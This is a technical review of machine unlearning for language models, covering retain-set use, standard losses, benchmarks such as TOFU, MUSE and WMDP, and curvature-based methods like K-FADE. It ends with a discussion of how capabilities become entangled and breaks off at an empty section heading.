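# Machine unlearning without retained data, and the entanglement of capabilities in language models

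## What unlearning is and what the retain set does

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The subject grew out of data protection law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because a language model can repeat personal details from its training text. Authors and newspapers have since sued AI companies over copyrighted training text, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that helps people build weapons. Retraining from scratch without the data would fully meet a deletion request, but retraining a modern language model for every request costs too much. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to edit the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

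The hard part of unlearning is preserving everything else the model has learned. Changes that make a model worse at one thing tend to make it worse at related things too, so most methods use a forget set of examples representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. They train the model away from the forget set while also training it on the retain set to preserve everything else. This assumes that someone has a retain set, which is often not the case.

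### Two goals under one name

The older goal is to match a retrained model. Take a training dataset $D$ and a forget set $F$ inside it, and let $R = D \setminus F$ be everything left over. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so training on $R$ gives a distribution of possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the standard definition: unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on $R$ alone. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by at most a tolerance $\tau$, under some chosen distance between weights or between outputs. A popular choice comes from differential privacy. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

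$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish any of this, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out.

Output suppression is the weaker goal of making unwanted outputs unlikely while changing other outputs as little as possible. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes it as the more pragmatic aim, because true removal often means modifying all the parameters, and even then full erasure is hard to guarantee. Many suppression requests have no forget set in the strict sense. For example, if a company wants its model to "forget" bomb-making, someone has to decide whether general chemistry should be suppressed too, and no list of training documents can settle that.

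A model can meet the goal of suppression without matching a retrained model. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles and trained another, the retrained model, without the articles in the forget set. The retrained model still scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about those articles, because the score counts word overlap with the right answer and a sensible guess overlaps a little. The model that had seen the articles scored 63.9. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reduced that to 0, which is perfect suppression but about 33 points below the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues give a case in which suppression removes too little. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces it had no right to use, then blocks the model from answering the questions in that dataset. The block may work perfectly while the model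 still solves other hard problems with a skill it learned from the traces. A retrained model would have that skill only if the remaining data could teach it.

Retraining a large language model without the forget set is usually infeasible. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore adopt a looser aim, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve all other content. Most language-model work also settles for a looser aim, using terms taken from retraining to describe methods that are much closer to suppression.

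The meaning of "retain set" depends on the goal of unlearning. If the goal is to match a retrained model, the retain set is $R$, which may run to trillions of words, and the model can keep a fact from the forget set if that fact also appears in $R$. If the goal is to suppress outputs, the retain set is a sample chosen to represent the behaviour worth preserving. It can contain text the model never trained on, and two teams can reasonably choose different samples. Without a retain set, a developer trying to match a retrained model lacks part of the definition of the target, whereas one trying to suppress outputs lacks a safeguard, which something else might replace.

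### The standard losses

Xu and colleagues write most optimisation-based methods as one objective to minimise,

$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega,$$

where $L_f$ is a removal loss, $L_r$ is the model's ordinary loss on retained data, and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving away from the original model. Without retained data, a method has to find a proxy for the examples in $L_r$ or drop the term. The methods below differ mainly in $L_f$.

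**Gradient ascent** is an attempt to undo what the examples in the forget set taught the model. It changes the weights to raise, rather than lower as in ordinary training, the model's loss at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in those examples, but it soon ruins the model when used alone.

**Gradient ascent with descent on retained data**, or gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that each step pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the retain set. A common variant replaces the descent term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the current and the original model on retained inputs. The descent term trains the model to predict the retain text, while the KL penalty keeps its predictions on that text close to the original model's.

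**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, who adapted a method for training on human preferences by keeping only the rejected answers. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, and let $\beta > 0$ be a setting. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

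$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight that starts at 1 for each example and shrinks as the example becomes less likely, so examples the model has already unlearned have little effect on further updates. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO doesn't need a retain set, though researchers often add a retain term.

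**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes the model's internal activations. On forget data, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a random unit vector times a constant (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). On retain data, a second term penalises any distance from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and also describes a close relative, CUT. CUT's design includes a retain term too, but instead of a random direction it uses the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it.

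### Four benchmarks and what each supplies to retain

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 pairs for each author. The forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 per cent of these authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Two further sets of questions, about real authors and world facts, measure damage to knowledge increasingly distant from the forget set.

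The MUSE benchmark has two parts. In News, BBC articles are randomly assigned to the forget set or the retain set, and the retain set has 1.6 million tokens. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is half a million tokens from a fan wiki about them, so the model must forget the text of the novels but keep its knowledge of their fictional world.

WMDP consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and unlearning aims to lower a model's score on them. Li and colleagues collected retain sets on ordinary biology and computing but did not use them, because CUT worked better when the retain text was plainly different from the forget text. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. The model kept most of its general ability, but its scores on virology and computer security, the harmless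 subjects nearest to the forget set, fell sharply. Li and colleagues attributed this drop to the retain set, which could not mark the boundary between what CUT should remove and what it should keep.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) supplies no training text. A method receives the model and the name of a famous person, and must remove the model's knowledge of that person. RWKU has a retain set, but only for testing. It contains 11,379 questions about closely related people and things, plus general ability tests.

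TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model, so researchers can test whether an unlearned model matches it. WMDP and RWKU don't include one and measure suppression instead. The retraining in TOFU and MUSE repeats only the fine-tuning stage. Both start from a pretrained model, and the large corpus used to train it belongs to neither the forget set nor the retain set.

### Three uses of retained data

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) describes the retain set as data used "to aid and assess" the preservation of performance. Papers less often mention a third use, which falls between these two.

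1. Computing the update. Retained examples enter the loss, as in gradient difference or RMU, and so influence every change to the weights.
2. Choosing settings and the stopping point. Somebody has to pick a learning rate, the weight on each term and the moment to stop, and usually does so by watching a score on retained data.
3. Measuring the damage. Retained examples show what the finished model has lost.

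MUSE uses one retain set for all three. Its stopping rule ends a run after the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which the score on retain-set questions is below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs at the latest. The rule also applies to plain gradient ascent and plain NPO, although neither uses retained data in its loss. The rule is rather crude. In Books, the retrained model scores 74.5 and the model before unlearning scores 66.9, so a run starts below the threshold and ends after one epoch unless unlearning raises the score to at least 74.5. In News, the rule stopped plain gradient ascent only after the retain score had reached 0.

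Tuning also uses retained data. Dorna and colleagues tested each method on TOFU with 27 different settings and chose among them by scores for memorisation and utility (general usefulness). Part of the utility score comes from the retain set. They left out privacy scores because those need a retrained model and fresh data from the same source, which a real developer would lack. They also found that how the settings are chosen can considerably change the ranking of methods.

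A method called "retain-set-free" usually does without the retain set only during training, and still uses it for tuning or evaluation. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) trains on the forget set alone by self-distillation, with the original model as teacher, and defines its setting as having no access to the retain set "during the unlearning process". But it compares methods at their best trade-off between forgetting and utility, and on MUSE utility is the score on retain-set questions. The paper lists the need for careful tuning as a limitation. The stopping point may need little supervision, since utility on TOFU stayed within 0.02 over tens of thousands of extra steps. However, the share of tokens to suppress must still be chosen, and the default of 50 per cent is based on tests that measured utility. A developer with no retained data would have to trust that this default also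 works for their model and data.

### Why the data may be missing

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why the original training data may be unavailable. Another organisation may have trained the model, the owner may have deleted old data to save storage, or retention policies and security concerns may prevent the owner from keeping it. The first is normal for anyone who downloads an open-weight language model, since few developers publish their pretraining corpus. In the third case, privacy rules that require a company to honour a deletion request may already have required it to discard the data that would help it do so cleanly.

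The forget set can be missing too. A model may have learned one fact from many documents, and Jin and colleagues say it is hard to find them all. They add that feeding private or copyrighted text back into a model to remove it risks leaking it again.

Access is therefore a matter of degree.

| What the developer holds | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The full training data | Any retain term, and in principle retraining itself |
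| A sample of the training data | Retain terms, tuning and damage tests, all blind to whatever the sample leaves out |
| Surrogate data: public, synthetic or generated examples | The same steps on stand-ins, with an error that depends on how far they differ from the original data |
| Statistics stored at training time, such as the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss | Updates that need only those statistics; no tests on actual examples |
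| The weights and the forget set | Losses on the forget set alone, with settings chosen by other means |

A developer can fall in different rows for different uses. Someone with none of the training data can still measure damage on a public exam such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, and many do. The exam shows whether the model still knows college biology, but it gives little information about the particular facts that appeared near the forget set in a corpus nobody can now inspect.

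RWKU provides less than the setting in the last row, with only the model's weights and the name of the person to be forgotten. Jin and colleagues therefore have the original model write texts about the person and use those as the forget set.

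## How retained data enters the unlearning update

A retain set can contribute a gradient and a curvature to each unlearning step. The gradient is the slope of the loss on the retained data at the current weights, and the curvature measures how fast the increase in that loss grows as the weights move away. A developer who has the forget set can often compute the gradient without any retained examples, but not the curvature.

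### The retain gradient follows from the forget gradient

Suppose the training data $D$ has $n$ examples and the forget set $F$ has $m$ of them. Write $L_D$, $L_F$ and $L_R$ for the model's average training loss on all the data, on the forget set and on the rest. Then

$$n L_D = m L_F + (n-m) L_R.$$

If training has converged to a minimum, the gradient of $L_D$ is zero there, so

$$\nabla L_R = -\frac{m}{n-m}\,\nabla L_F.$$

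Basaran and colleagues use this identity to unlearn without any retained examples. Their method requires the forget set and the size of the rest of the training data.

The minus sign means that a very small step of gradient ascent on the forget set also lowers the retained loss. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, a step that raises the forget loss by 1 lowers the retained loss by about 0.01, to first order. The damage comes from the second-order terms, which soon outweigh this small gain. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) likewise observes that the retain gradient is close to zero at the start if the model has already been trained on the retained data.

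A KL penalty on the retain set is at its minimum at the original model, so its gradient there is exactly zero, even if training never converged. The first step of any method with a KL penalty is therefore the same as it would be without a retain set.

To approximate the retrained model, one can take a Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to $L_R$. If $H_R$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_R$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the step is

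$$\theta - H_R^{-1}\nabla L_R \;=\; \theta + \frac{m}{n-m}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F.$$

Only $H_R$ now depends on retained data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from surrogate data. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that take images and text, subtracts the forget set's share from a matrix stored after fine-tuning. The identity is accurate only to the extent that training has converged, and Basaran and colleagues' guarantees also assume a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with one minimum), which neural networks do not have.

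### Deriving the Gauss–Newton step

Output suppression leads to the same kind of update without assuming convergence. The derivation below follows *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026).

Let $\Delta$ be a small change to the weights, and let $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's distribution over the next token after input $x$. The average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on retained inputs is zero when $\Delta = 0$ and never negative, so it has no first-order term. The leading term is quadratic:

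$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta.$$

The matrix $G$ is the retain curvature, also called the Gauss–Newton matrix. It equals the average of $J^\top H J$ over retained inputs, where $J$ contains the derivative of each output score with respect to each weight and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) notes that a matrix of this form is always positive semi-definite, which means that no change to the weights can have a negative cost. There is another way to write it:

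$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,q^\top\big], \qquad q = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Computing $G$ therefore takes retained inputs but no correct answers to go with them.

Now let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss, so that a step $\Delta$ raises that loss by about $g^\top \Delta$. The best step under a limit $b$ on the change in retained outputs solves

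$$\max_\Delta \; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top G \Delta \le b.$$

At the solution, the gradient of the objective is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $g = \mu G\Delta$ for some positive number $\mu$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the direction $G^{-1}g$, the Gauss–Newton step. This step divides the forget gradient's component in each principal direction of $G$ by the curvature there, so the update is smaller in directions where retained outputs are more sensitive.

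The same algebra gives the least possible damage. Fix the amount of forgetting at one unit, $g^\top\Delta = 1$. The cheapest step is then $\Delta = G^{-1}g / (g^\top G^{-1} g)$, and substituting it into the quadratic gives a retain cost of

$$\frac{1}{2\,g^\top G^{-1} g}.$$

The change in retained outputs serves here as a proxy for the rise in retained loss. Under the approximation, this change grows with the square of the amount forgotten, so doubling the forgetting quadruples it.

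Plain gradient ascent moves along $g$. One unit of forgetting then requires the step $\Delta = g/(g^\top g)$, which is the Gauss–Newton step with $G$ replaced by the identity matrix. This step does damage of $g^\top G g / 2(g^\top g)^2$ to retained knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) explains that the gradient is the steepest direction only if step length is Euclidean, and that other measures of length lead to other updates. Plain ascent in effect treats any two changes of equal Euclidean length as equally damaging to retained knowledge.

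### Missing information and entanglement

A model with two weights shows how wrong that assumption can be. Let $g = (1,1)$, so both weights are equally useful for forgetting.

| Retain curvature $G$ | Cost of plain ascent | Cost of Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 0.1) | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| diag(10, 10) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With $G = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$, retained outputs depend heavily on weight 1 and hardly at all on weight 2. Plain ascent moves both weights by 0.5, and the resulting damage to retained outputs is $(10 + 0.1)/8 \approx 1.26$. Gauss–Newton moves weight 1 by about 0.01 and weight 2 by about 0.99, which achieves the same amount of forgetting with about a twenty-fifth of the damage. Plain ascent does more damage because it uses no information about the retain set.

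With $G = \mathrm{diag}(10, 10)$, retained outputs depend heavily on both weights. The two methods take the same step and do the same damage to retained outputs, 2.5. This damage comes from entanglement, and no amount of retained data would reduce it for this forget gradient. If both entries were 0.1, the methods would still take the same step, but the damage would be only 0.025 and a developer could manage without a retain set.

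The gap between the methods therefore depends on how uneven the curvature is. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, the Kantorovich inequality limits the gap, measured as a ratio, to $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$. The example has $\kappa = 100$ and reaches the limit of 25.5. In neural networks, as McKinney and colleagues point out, $G$ is often close to singular, so $\kappa$ is huge, the limit is very loose, and the actual gap depends on the direction of $g$.

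In a real network, the cheap directions are rarely single weights. Rotate the first example by 45 degrees, so that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (\sqrt{2},\, 0).$$

The damage to retained outputs is still 1.26 for plain ascent and 0.05 for the less damaging step, but that step is now about $(0.71, -0.69)$. It changes weight 2 a lot, even though weight 2 has no effect on the forget loss, because this cancels most of the damage from changing weight 1. Both diagonal entries of $G$ are 5.05, so a method that keeps only the diagonal would treat the two weights as equally important and take the same step as plain ascent.

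### How an ordinary retain term uses the curvature

Most methods never compute $G$. They add a retain term to the loss and take many small steps, which brings in the same information gradually. Under the quadratic approximation, with $g$ held fixed and a KL penalty of weight 1, each step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta\,(g - G\Delta).$$

The first step is plain ascent, since $\Delta$ starts at zero. Once the weights have moved, the penalty subtracts $G\Delta$ from $g$, most strongly in the directions where retained outputs have changed most. The process settles when $g = G\Delta$, at the Gauss–Newton step $\Delta = G^{-1}g$.

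In the first example with $\eta = 0.1$, weight 1 reaches its final value of 0.1 in one step, while weight 2 moves slowly towards 10. After ten steps, the increase in retained loss for one unit of forgetting has fallen from 1.26 to about 0.09, most of the way to its limit of 0.05. But weight 2 needs hundreds of steps to get near its own limit, and raising the learning rate above 0.2 makes weight 1 oscillate with growing swings. Each step of a real run also estimates the gradient of the retained loss from a small batch of text. McKinney and colleagues blame small samples and delicate tuning for the limited success of such methods, and propose instead computing the curvature over the whole retain set before each step.

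### K-FADE

Their method, K-FADE, has to deal with the size of $G$, which has a row and a column for every weight. It updates only the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and approximates $G$ with an older technique called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer that multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient for one token is the outer product of $a$ and $u$, where $u$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $u$ vary independently, which splits the layer's block of $G$ into a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

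$$G_W \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[u u^\top].$$

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 14,000 outputs, the full block would have about $3 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 212 million. Inverting the block requires inverting only these two factors. If $V$ is the forget gradient reshaped to match $W$, the Gauss–Newton step for the layer is $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ shrinks the step's response to input patterns that are common in retained text, and multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks changes to the layer's output that would disturb retained predictions. EK-FAC, a refinement, makes a second pass over the data to correct the eigenvalues.

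The algorithm is short:

1. Split the forget set into as many equal parts as there will be steps.
2. Fit $A$ and $S$ on the retain set at the current weights, giving an approximate curvature $\tilde{G}$.
3. Average the forget gradient $g$ over one part and compute $r = (\tilde{G} + \lambda I)^{-1} g$.
4. Add $\alpha\, r / \sqrt{g^\top r}$ to the weights, and return to step 2 with the next part.

The damping term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable when $\tilde{G}$ is nearly singular. A very large $\lambda$ would outweigh the curvature and turn the update back into plain ascent. The square root in step 4 scales each step so that, if $\tilde{G}$ were exact and the damping negligible, the step would change retained outputs by a KL divergence of $\alpha^2/2$, however entangled the forget set was. Greater entanglement would then mean less forgetting per step.

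For the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, changing only layers 3 to 6. Four steps used the biology forget corpus, with 4,000 Wikitext sequences of 512 tokens as the retain set. The other four used the cybersecurity forget corpus, with a retain set of 4,000 Wikitext sequences and 4,000 from WMDP's cybersecurity retain corpus. The forget loss was a margin between the score of the correct token and the scores of all other tokens.

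They compared the result with published versions of the same model unlearned by RMU and by ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless, fluent text on the forget topics. Besides WMDP and MMLU, they used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversation out of 10, and a new test based on Alpaca, a collection of instructions. In this test, they measured the average KL divergence per token between the original and unlearned models on the original model's answers to 30,000 of the instructions.

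| | Original | K-FADE | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, % (lower is better) | 64.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, % (lower is better) | 44.7 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| MMLU, % | 58.4 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.91 | 6.71 | 6.86 |
| KL on Alpaca, × 10⁻² (lower is better) | 0 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

All three methods bring WMDP accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and the differences on MMLU are small. K-FADE's gain is in the last row, where its KL is a little over half of RMU's and the confidence intervals do not overlap. This fits the derivation, since K-FADE is designed to limit this kind of change. However, the methods also use different losses and layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curvature.

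McKinney and colleagues also ran an ablation on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a smaller model, in which they kept the method fixed, took a single step, and varied the estimate of $G$. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. A diagonal estimate could eventually match the retrained model on the forget set, but only with much greater damage to retained outputs and utility, as the rotated example would predict. Fitting $G$ on both the forget and retain sets generally made the updates less specific. Using fewer retained examples reduced accuracy only slightly, so the sample may not need to be large.

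Tests on TOFU also show that damage remains even with the right retain set. For Llama-2-7B, the retained authors' own question-and-answer pairs went into $G$, and K-FADE removed 10 per cent of the authors in one step. The resulting model's outputs on the forget set were statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained model's, but its score for word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors was 0.52, against 0.98 for the retrained model. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO and the strongest baseline at matching the retrained model, scored 0.44. The remaining loss may come from entanglement, from a step too long for a quadratic approximation, or from important interactions that K-FAC left out, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

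### What generic retain text protects

McKinney and colleagues did not use Alpaca instructions to fit $G$, and the biology steps used only Wikipedia articles. The low KL on Alpaca therefore suggests that the curvature measured on generic text also applies to quite different tasks. This is plausible if a layer's most sensitive directions are used for grammar, common facts and other things involved in most English text. A developer without the original data could then protect much of a model's ordinary behaviour with a few million tokens of public text.

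But the average doesn't show where the damage is. K-FADE's advantage over RMU comes from the many answers that hardly change, and it does about as much damage to the worst-affected answers. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model produced strings of repeated fragments, with a KL of 17.8. It also failed when asked to turn a finding about a mutant peptide into a scientific statement, and when asked to compare two DNA sequences. If each answer counts equally in the average, a mean of 0.029 would allow about 50 answers out of 30,000 to be as bad as these. Those answers would make up only 0.2 per cent of Alpaca, but they could cover most of its questions about cell biology.

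McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE's heaviest damage centred on cell biology, virology and genetics, and attribute this to how directly the method targets a forget set of virology papers. The choice of retain text could also contribute. Suppose the true retain curvature is diag(10, 10), but the sample contains almost nothing that depends on weight 2, so the developer measures diag(10, 0.1). Gauss–Newton then puts nearly the whole update on weight 2, which raises the true retain loss by 4.9, compared with 2.5 for plain ascent. A curvature estimate can thus be worse than none if it is far too low for some weights, because the method concentrates the update on those weights.

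Wikitext probably contains little about how viruses enter cells, so the biology steps may have had a gap of this kind. Harmless and hazardous virology may also be so entangled that better retain text would not have helped. Fitting $G$ on WMDP's biology retain set, which the biology steps did not use, would have helped distinguish these two possibilities. The cybersecurity steps did use retain text from their own subject, and the three worst K-FADE answers that McKinney and colleagues print are all about biology. This is only weak evidence for the gap, because the two sets of steps also differed in forget corpus and step size.

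### Projecting away from retain gradients

Reducing the limit $b$ to zero gives the strict form of the same constraint. Because $G$ is an average of outer products $qq^\top$, the quantity $\Delta^\top G \Delta$ is the average of $(q^\top\Delta)^2$. It is zero only if $\Delta$ is at right angles to every retained gradient $q$. The best update that meets this condition is the forget gradient with everything along those retained gradients removed. If the columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis for them, the update is

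$$\Delta \propto (I - UU^\top)\,g.$$

The damped step in K-FADE approaches this direction as $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided that $g$ has a component in the null space of $\tilde{G}$. The step divides that component by $\lambda$, so it dominates when $\lambda$ is tiny.

Projection was already used in continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) traces that history and uses projection to protect earlier unlearning from later requests. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply projection to retained data in language models. They prove that an update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to first order, exactly when it is orthogonal to all the retain gradients. They measure angles to account for how the optimiser rescales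 each weight. Their method, GU, can be added to any gradient-based unlearning loss.

The strict rule can be too restrictive. With $G = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$, both directions affect retained outputs, so projection allows no forgetting, although Gauss–Newton can forget with a penalty of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their update vanishes when the forget gradient lies within the span of the retain gradients. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) shows that each retained example with an independent gradient removes one dimension from the set of safe weights. A large language model may have trained on far more tokens than it has weights, so exact projection could leave no direction for the update. Practical methods therefore project away from the gradients of a small sample of retained data.

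Averaging those gradients before projecting loses most of the protection. The mean retain gradient is close to zero at the starting model, so removing it from the update changes little. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that a curvature term remains in the retained loss after this removal. Large individual gradients can cancel in the mean, but their outer products cannot, so $G$ keeps information that the mean gradient loses.

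Shamsian and colleagues compared the two methods by making Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model, forget one speaker at a time. Before unlearning, the model got 11.1 per cent of words wrong on other speech. Projecting the update away from each retained gradient in a batch raised this to 26.9 per cent on average over five speakers, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Projecting away from the mean gradient gave 29.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 14.1, so it worked for some speakers and failed badly for others. When the update was restricted to small added matrices, the error rate was 16.4 per cent with per-example projection and 41.2 per cent with the mean gradient. Adding ordinary training on the retain set lowered the per-example error rate to 14.0 per cent.

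GU builds its basis from gradients of a KL penalty on small retain batches. These gradients are zero at the original model, so GU has nothing to project away from until the weights begin to change. Zhou and colleagues tested it on TOFU with 72 combinations of model size, forget-set size and loss. GU still improved the model's ability to reproduce retained text in 66 of them and overall utility in 62, but it made forgetting worse in 21. How it achieves the gains is less clear. With SimNPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, GU cut the reproduction score on the forget set from 0.28 to 0.12 whether it stored 1, 8 or 32 directions for each weight matrix, and utility stayed at 0.59 or 0.60. More directions should have helped if the benefit came from identifying a large space to protect.

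On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, projection sometimes protected the model by undoing the unlearning. Weighted gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP score to 24.6 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell to 25.5, close to guessing. Adding GU raised MMLU to 55.0 but also raised WMDP to 38.2, most of the way back to the original 44.5. Gradient difference with GU scored 23.8 on WMDP but only 49.4 on MMLU. K-FADE, which also removed biology, scored 27.7 and 57.2 on the same base model. The two papers tuned their methods separately, so this is only a rough comparison, but it favours weighting each direction by its curvature over excluding a few directions entirely. Zhou and colleagues list the need for a representative retain set as a limitation of GU. K-FADE has the same limitation, because it can only avoid damage that is measurable on its retain text.

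## How capabilities become entangled, and whether entanglement causes the damage

Even a perfect retain set cannot prevent all the damage when retained knowledge depends on the same weights that unlearning has to change. This overlap comes from training. If training could have made the retained knowledge and the knowledge to be removed depend on different weights, some of the damage is specific to that model, and a developer without retained data might do better by starting from a different one.

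### How training leads to shared weights

Very different tasks use many of the same skills. To explain how to make a toxin, a model has to parse the question, recall facts, put the steps in order and write grammatical English. It needs nearly all of these skills to explain how to bake bread. Gradient ascent on a text about toxins lowers the probability of every word in it, including "then" and "the", so part of the forget gradient acts on weights the model uses for English in general. There may be few such weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons (units in the feed-forward layers) control one grammatical behaviour. An update that disturbed those neurons could cause grammatical errors in text on any subject.

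Correlations in the training data also entangle subjects. If a senator and a bill nearly always appear in the same articles, one internal feature for the pair predicts the text about as well as two separate features would, so the ordinary training loss doesn't reward the model for keeping them apart. Making the model forget the senator but keep the bill then requires a distinction that the model may not have learned.

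A model may also have more features to represent than a layer has dimensions. A layer whose activations have $d$ entries can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more than $d$ features by using directions that are nearly at right angles, which works if only a few features are active at once. The usual evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). But the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For instance, the features may be exactly at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons.

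Under superposition, unlearning one subject would also damage unrelated ones. If unlearning deletes one feature's direction from a layer, any other feature at an angle $\varphi$ to it loses a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of its squared length. With three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, deleting one removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others and leaves them pointing in opposite directions, so they cancel when both are active. The effect is much weaker in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096, so deleting one feature hardly affects the rest. Deleting 400 features removes about a tenth of the squared length of every other feature, whatever its subject.

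### The dual-use argument

All of this sharing is incidental, meaning a different training run might have avoided some of it. Other overlap is in the knowledge itself. Facts about how a virus enters a cell are useful for designing both a vaccine and a weapon, however the model's weights are arranged.

This is the basis of an argument that nobody can selectively remove dangerous capabilities. Suppose a harmful task and a harmless task that the model must keep both require some knowledge $K$. A model that can still do the harmless task must still have $K$, so it has what the harmful task requires. For example, writing secure code requires understanding how attackers exploit insecure code, and the chemistry behind new drugs also explains toxic compounds.

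The argument also applies to single facts. If facts $A$ and $B$ together imply $C$, a model that can reason may work out $C$ again after unlearning has removed it. The developer could remove $A$ or $B$ as well, but might need both for harmless purposes. Disabling inference would make the model much less useful. The remaining option is to train the model to reason normally except when $A$ and $B$ would lead to $C$, but this exception is likely to be shallow and easy to get around with a different prompt. On the benchmark *FaithUn* (2025), existing methods sometimes left connected knowledge that they should have removed and sometimes erased irrelevant knowledge.

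The argument is sound for tasks that need exactly the same knowledge, but few pairs of tasks do. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a developer only has to remove knowledge of one that is indispensable and has few harmless uses. A private person's phone number is an even easier case, since almost no other facts can be inferred from it or used to infer it. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the removed data, a model that can still infer $C$ from $A$ and $B$ has not failed, because the retrained model would also infer $C$ if $A$ and $B$ were in the remaining data. Dual-use overlap is mainly a problem when the goal is to suppress outputs.

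The argument also doesn't apply to incidental sharing. When a model loses some of its knowledge of history after unlearning biology, little of that loss occurs because the two subjects depend on the same facts. A model that stored the two subjects more separately should lose less history for the same amount of biology forgotten. Testing this requires a way to measure entanglement and a way to vary it.

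### Measuring entanglement

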